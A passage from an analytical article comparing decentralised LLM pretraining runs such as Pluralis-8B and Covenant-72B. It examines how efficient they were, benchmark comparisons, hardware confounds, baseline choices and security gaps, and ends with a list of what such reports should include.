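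The company's share also affects how much the run shows about faults. In the first stage, which ran only on Pluralis machines, almost every averaging round was complete. In a middle stage that Avraham and colleagues examined closely, at least one machine often received results from only three of the four averaging machines, and some rounds went worse. The run is good evidence that volunteers can supply the middle of a pipeline, but it did not test whether they could run a whole one.

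### Covenant-72B and its unused updates

In Covenant-72B, from the company Covenant AI, each peer trained a complete copy of the model and sent a compressed pseudo-gradient every 30 steps. At least 70 different peers contributed over the run. The true number may be higher, because peers were counted by registration numbers, which can pass from one peer to another.

*Covenant-72B* reports that its peers trained for 20 minutes in each round and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1 trained for 38 minutes and exchanged updates for 8.3 minutes, which gives 82.1%. Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1's exchange at seven minutes, which would give 84%. On either figure, Covenant-72B spent a larger share of its time computing, even though its model was about seven times as large and its peers exchanged updates more often.

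But 94.5% does not measure how much work reached the model, because Gauntlet accepted updates from only 16.9 of the 24.4 peers that submitted them in an average round. Multiplying 94.5% by 16.9/24.4 gives about 65%, which is closer to goodput. If the 1.1 trillion tokens include only accepted work, and the rejected peers also did a full round of training, the network performed about 6.9 × 10²³ operations, of which 4.8 × 10²³ contributed to the model. Some rejected peers may have cheated and done much less work. The 65% is close to Pluralis-8B's 63% only by coincidence, because the 65% accounts for waiting and rejected updates, while the 63% compares tokens per rated operation with a data centre's.

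The organisers also changed the training settings during the run. Because fewer peers took part than planned, the organisers held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps to reach their token target. When the loss stopped improving near step 110,000, they cut the outer optimiser's step size from 1 to 0.65, which helped. The final scores therefore reflect these decisions as well as the method.

### What the benchmark scores can and cannot show

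The Covenant team compared its model with two earlier decentralised models and several trained in data centres, including LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
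| Estimated operations | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
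| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, and most of its losses were narrow. The Covenant team warns that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in data, tokenisers (the software that splits text into tokens), training recipes and token budgets. The team suspects that data and recipes, not decentralised training, explain the model's lower scores.

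The same differences could explain its higher scores. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have since become better at selecting web text, so better data may be a large part of why the newer model matched it with about half the tokens. The team also mentions experiments on identical data in which its method did better than ordinary training on some of the same tests. Those comparisons are better controlled but much smaller.

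Consilience used almost five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on every test, and its MMLU score is about what guessing would give on four-option questions. Comparing uncontrolled scores could therefore wrongly suggest that more computing makes a model worse. Part of the difference may come from Consilience's training text, which included many languages and computer code, skills these English tests barely measure.

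It would be fairer to compare a run with a conventional model trained at about the same time with about the same amount of computation. Epoch AI does this for INTELLECT-1 and estimates that its general capability is similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B's, a small model from Alibaba.

### When delay and hardware vary together

In Pluralis-8B, contributors with the shortest network delays processed about 98 batches a minute, while those with the longest processed about 58. Avraham and colleagues warn against attributing this drop of about 40% to delay alone, because the two groups also had different hardware. Half of the machines with delays under 20 milliseconds used the L40S, a data-centre card that had the highest average output in the run, while no machine with a delay of 60 to 80 milliseconds had one.

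The mix of cards could account for roughly 26 of the 40 batches a minute that separate the two groups. This estimate assumes that delay has no effect, that L40S cards always process their average of 108 batches a minute, and that all other cards process 58. The nearest group would then average 0.51 × 108 + 0.49 × 58, or about 84. The true share could be larger or smaller, because the other cards are not all alike and the L40S average partly reflects those cards' good connections.

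Confounding also affects the ranking of the cards. The L40S outperformed the RTX PRO 6000 by 108 batches to 95, although the RTX PRO 6000 has a rated speed about 39% higher, perhaps only because more L40S cards had good connections. A tester could separate the effect of the card from that of its connection by comparing cards of one type across the range of delays, or by adding artificial delay to identical machines.

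Two other comparisons within the run have similar problems. RTX 4090 cards fell from about 32% of contributors' machines to 9%, while the L40S rose from 29% to 35%, so early and late results come from different mixes of hardware. Output also did not change with bandwidth, but Pluralis had turned away every machine below 200 megabits per second. The result therefore shows only that extra bandwidth above that minimum did not help, not how much slower connections would have reduced output.

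### Choosing a weak rival

The choice of baseline can exaggerate an advantage. Douillard reports that Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation would have allowed. But the baseline was synchronous training without the extra bandwidth that a company would normally reserve for it.

A chart in the same article shows that Decoupled DiLoCo had a goodput of 88% under simulated hardware failures and conventional training 27%, which makes Decoupled DiLoCo look 3.3 times as good. But the conventional system restarts completely after each failure. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a goodput of 58% for an elastic system, which reduces the advantage to 1.5 times. The elastic system is the more realistic baseline, because Google's Gemini team had already described elastic training in 2025.

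### Which run was the largest?

In March 2026 the Covenant team described its pretraining run as the largest collaborative one over distributed machines, in both compute and model size. Later that month 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, said in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, 48% larger than Covenant-72B, and called it the largest decentralised AI model on record.

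0G Labs may be right about parameters, but its announcement gives no token count, so it doesn't show which run used more computing. To match Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a 107-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 740 billion tokens. Training it on 10 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a tenth of INTELLECT-1's total. A developer can stop training a very large model after a short demonstration, so the number of parameters shows only that the system could hold the model and exchange its updates.

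The two claims also concern different kinds of run. Covenant-72B was open to outsiders, while 0G Labs describes technology it developed with China Mobile, a telecoms operator, and doesn't say that strangers took part in the original run. It says that training ran over ordinary connections of one gigabit per second, and it promises to retrain the model publicly and release the weights, checkpoints and test results. A token count and a loss curve from the retraining would make a comparison possible.

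### Why finishing an open run does not prove security

Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B both accepted machines from strangers and produced working models. However, neither team reports deliberately adding attackers, and nobody knows how many hostile participants applied.

Pluralis relied mostly on checks before admitting a machine, including one that its software was unmodified. The published averaging procedure then weighted each admitted machine's values by the number of samples it had processed and added them to the total. As with any plain average, one machine that sent extreme values could have done serious damage. Avraham and colleagues tested machines that dropped out or hung, but not machines that sent false values.

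Even a large group of strangers may contain no attackers. If one operator in 100 were hostile, a random group of 176 would include no hostile operators about 17% of the time. For the 70 peers known to have contributed to Covenant-72B, the chance is about 49%. Attackers also had little to gain by spoiling either model. A network that trained a commercially valuable model would attract more attackers.

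Covenant-72B had stronger protection after admission, because Gauntlet scored updates and limited their size. But the rejected updates can't all be counted as stopped attacks, because *Covenant-72B* groups low-quality updates with those that looked dishonest.

### What every report should include

Each of these runs would be easier to compare with the others if its organisers had published the following.

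- The number of parameters and tokens, and the total operations, with the method of counting them. If compression makes the trained model smaller than the network it represents, the report should give both sizes.
- The number of machines that joined over the run, the usual number at one time, the number of separate operators, the GPUs per peer, and the number of copies of each parameter that average together.
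- The admission rules and any cap, with the number of applicants (not requests) that the organisers turned away and the reasons.
- The operator's share of the machines and of the rated computing power, and a list of the jobs that only its machines could do.
- The measured bandwidth and delay of the peers, broken down by type of GPU.
- Joins, departures and participation rate over time, including the worst stretch. Failures that the testers caused on purpose belong in a separate list.
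- Tokens per TFLOP and the share of rated speed achieved, for the whole run as well as its best period, along with the share of submitted work that the system discarded.
- A reference run with the same model, data and learning-rate schedule, and the loss on unseen text for both runs. If a complete reference costs too much, the organisers can restart from a copy saved just before each major disturbance and train on a dedicated cluster until the loss recovers. For Pluralis-8B, 5,000 extra steps from step 38,000 would have cost about 8% of the original training.
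- Any change that the organisers made to the training settings during the run, and their reason for it.
- The number of attackers that the testers planted, what those attackers knew, how many the system caught, and how many honest peers it wrongly rejected. If the testers planted none, the report should state that the run did not measure resistance to attack.
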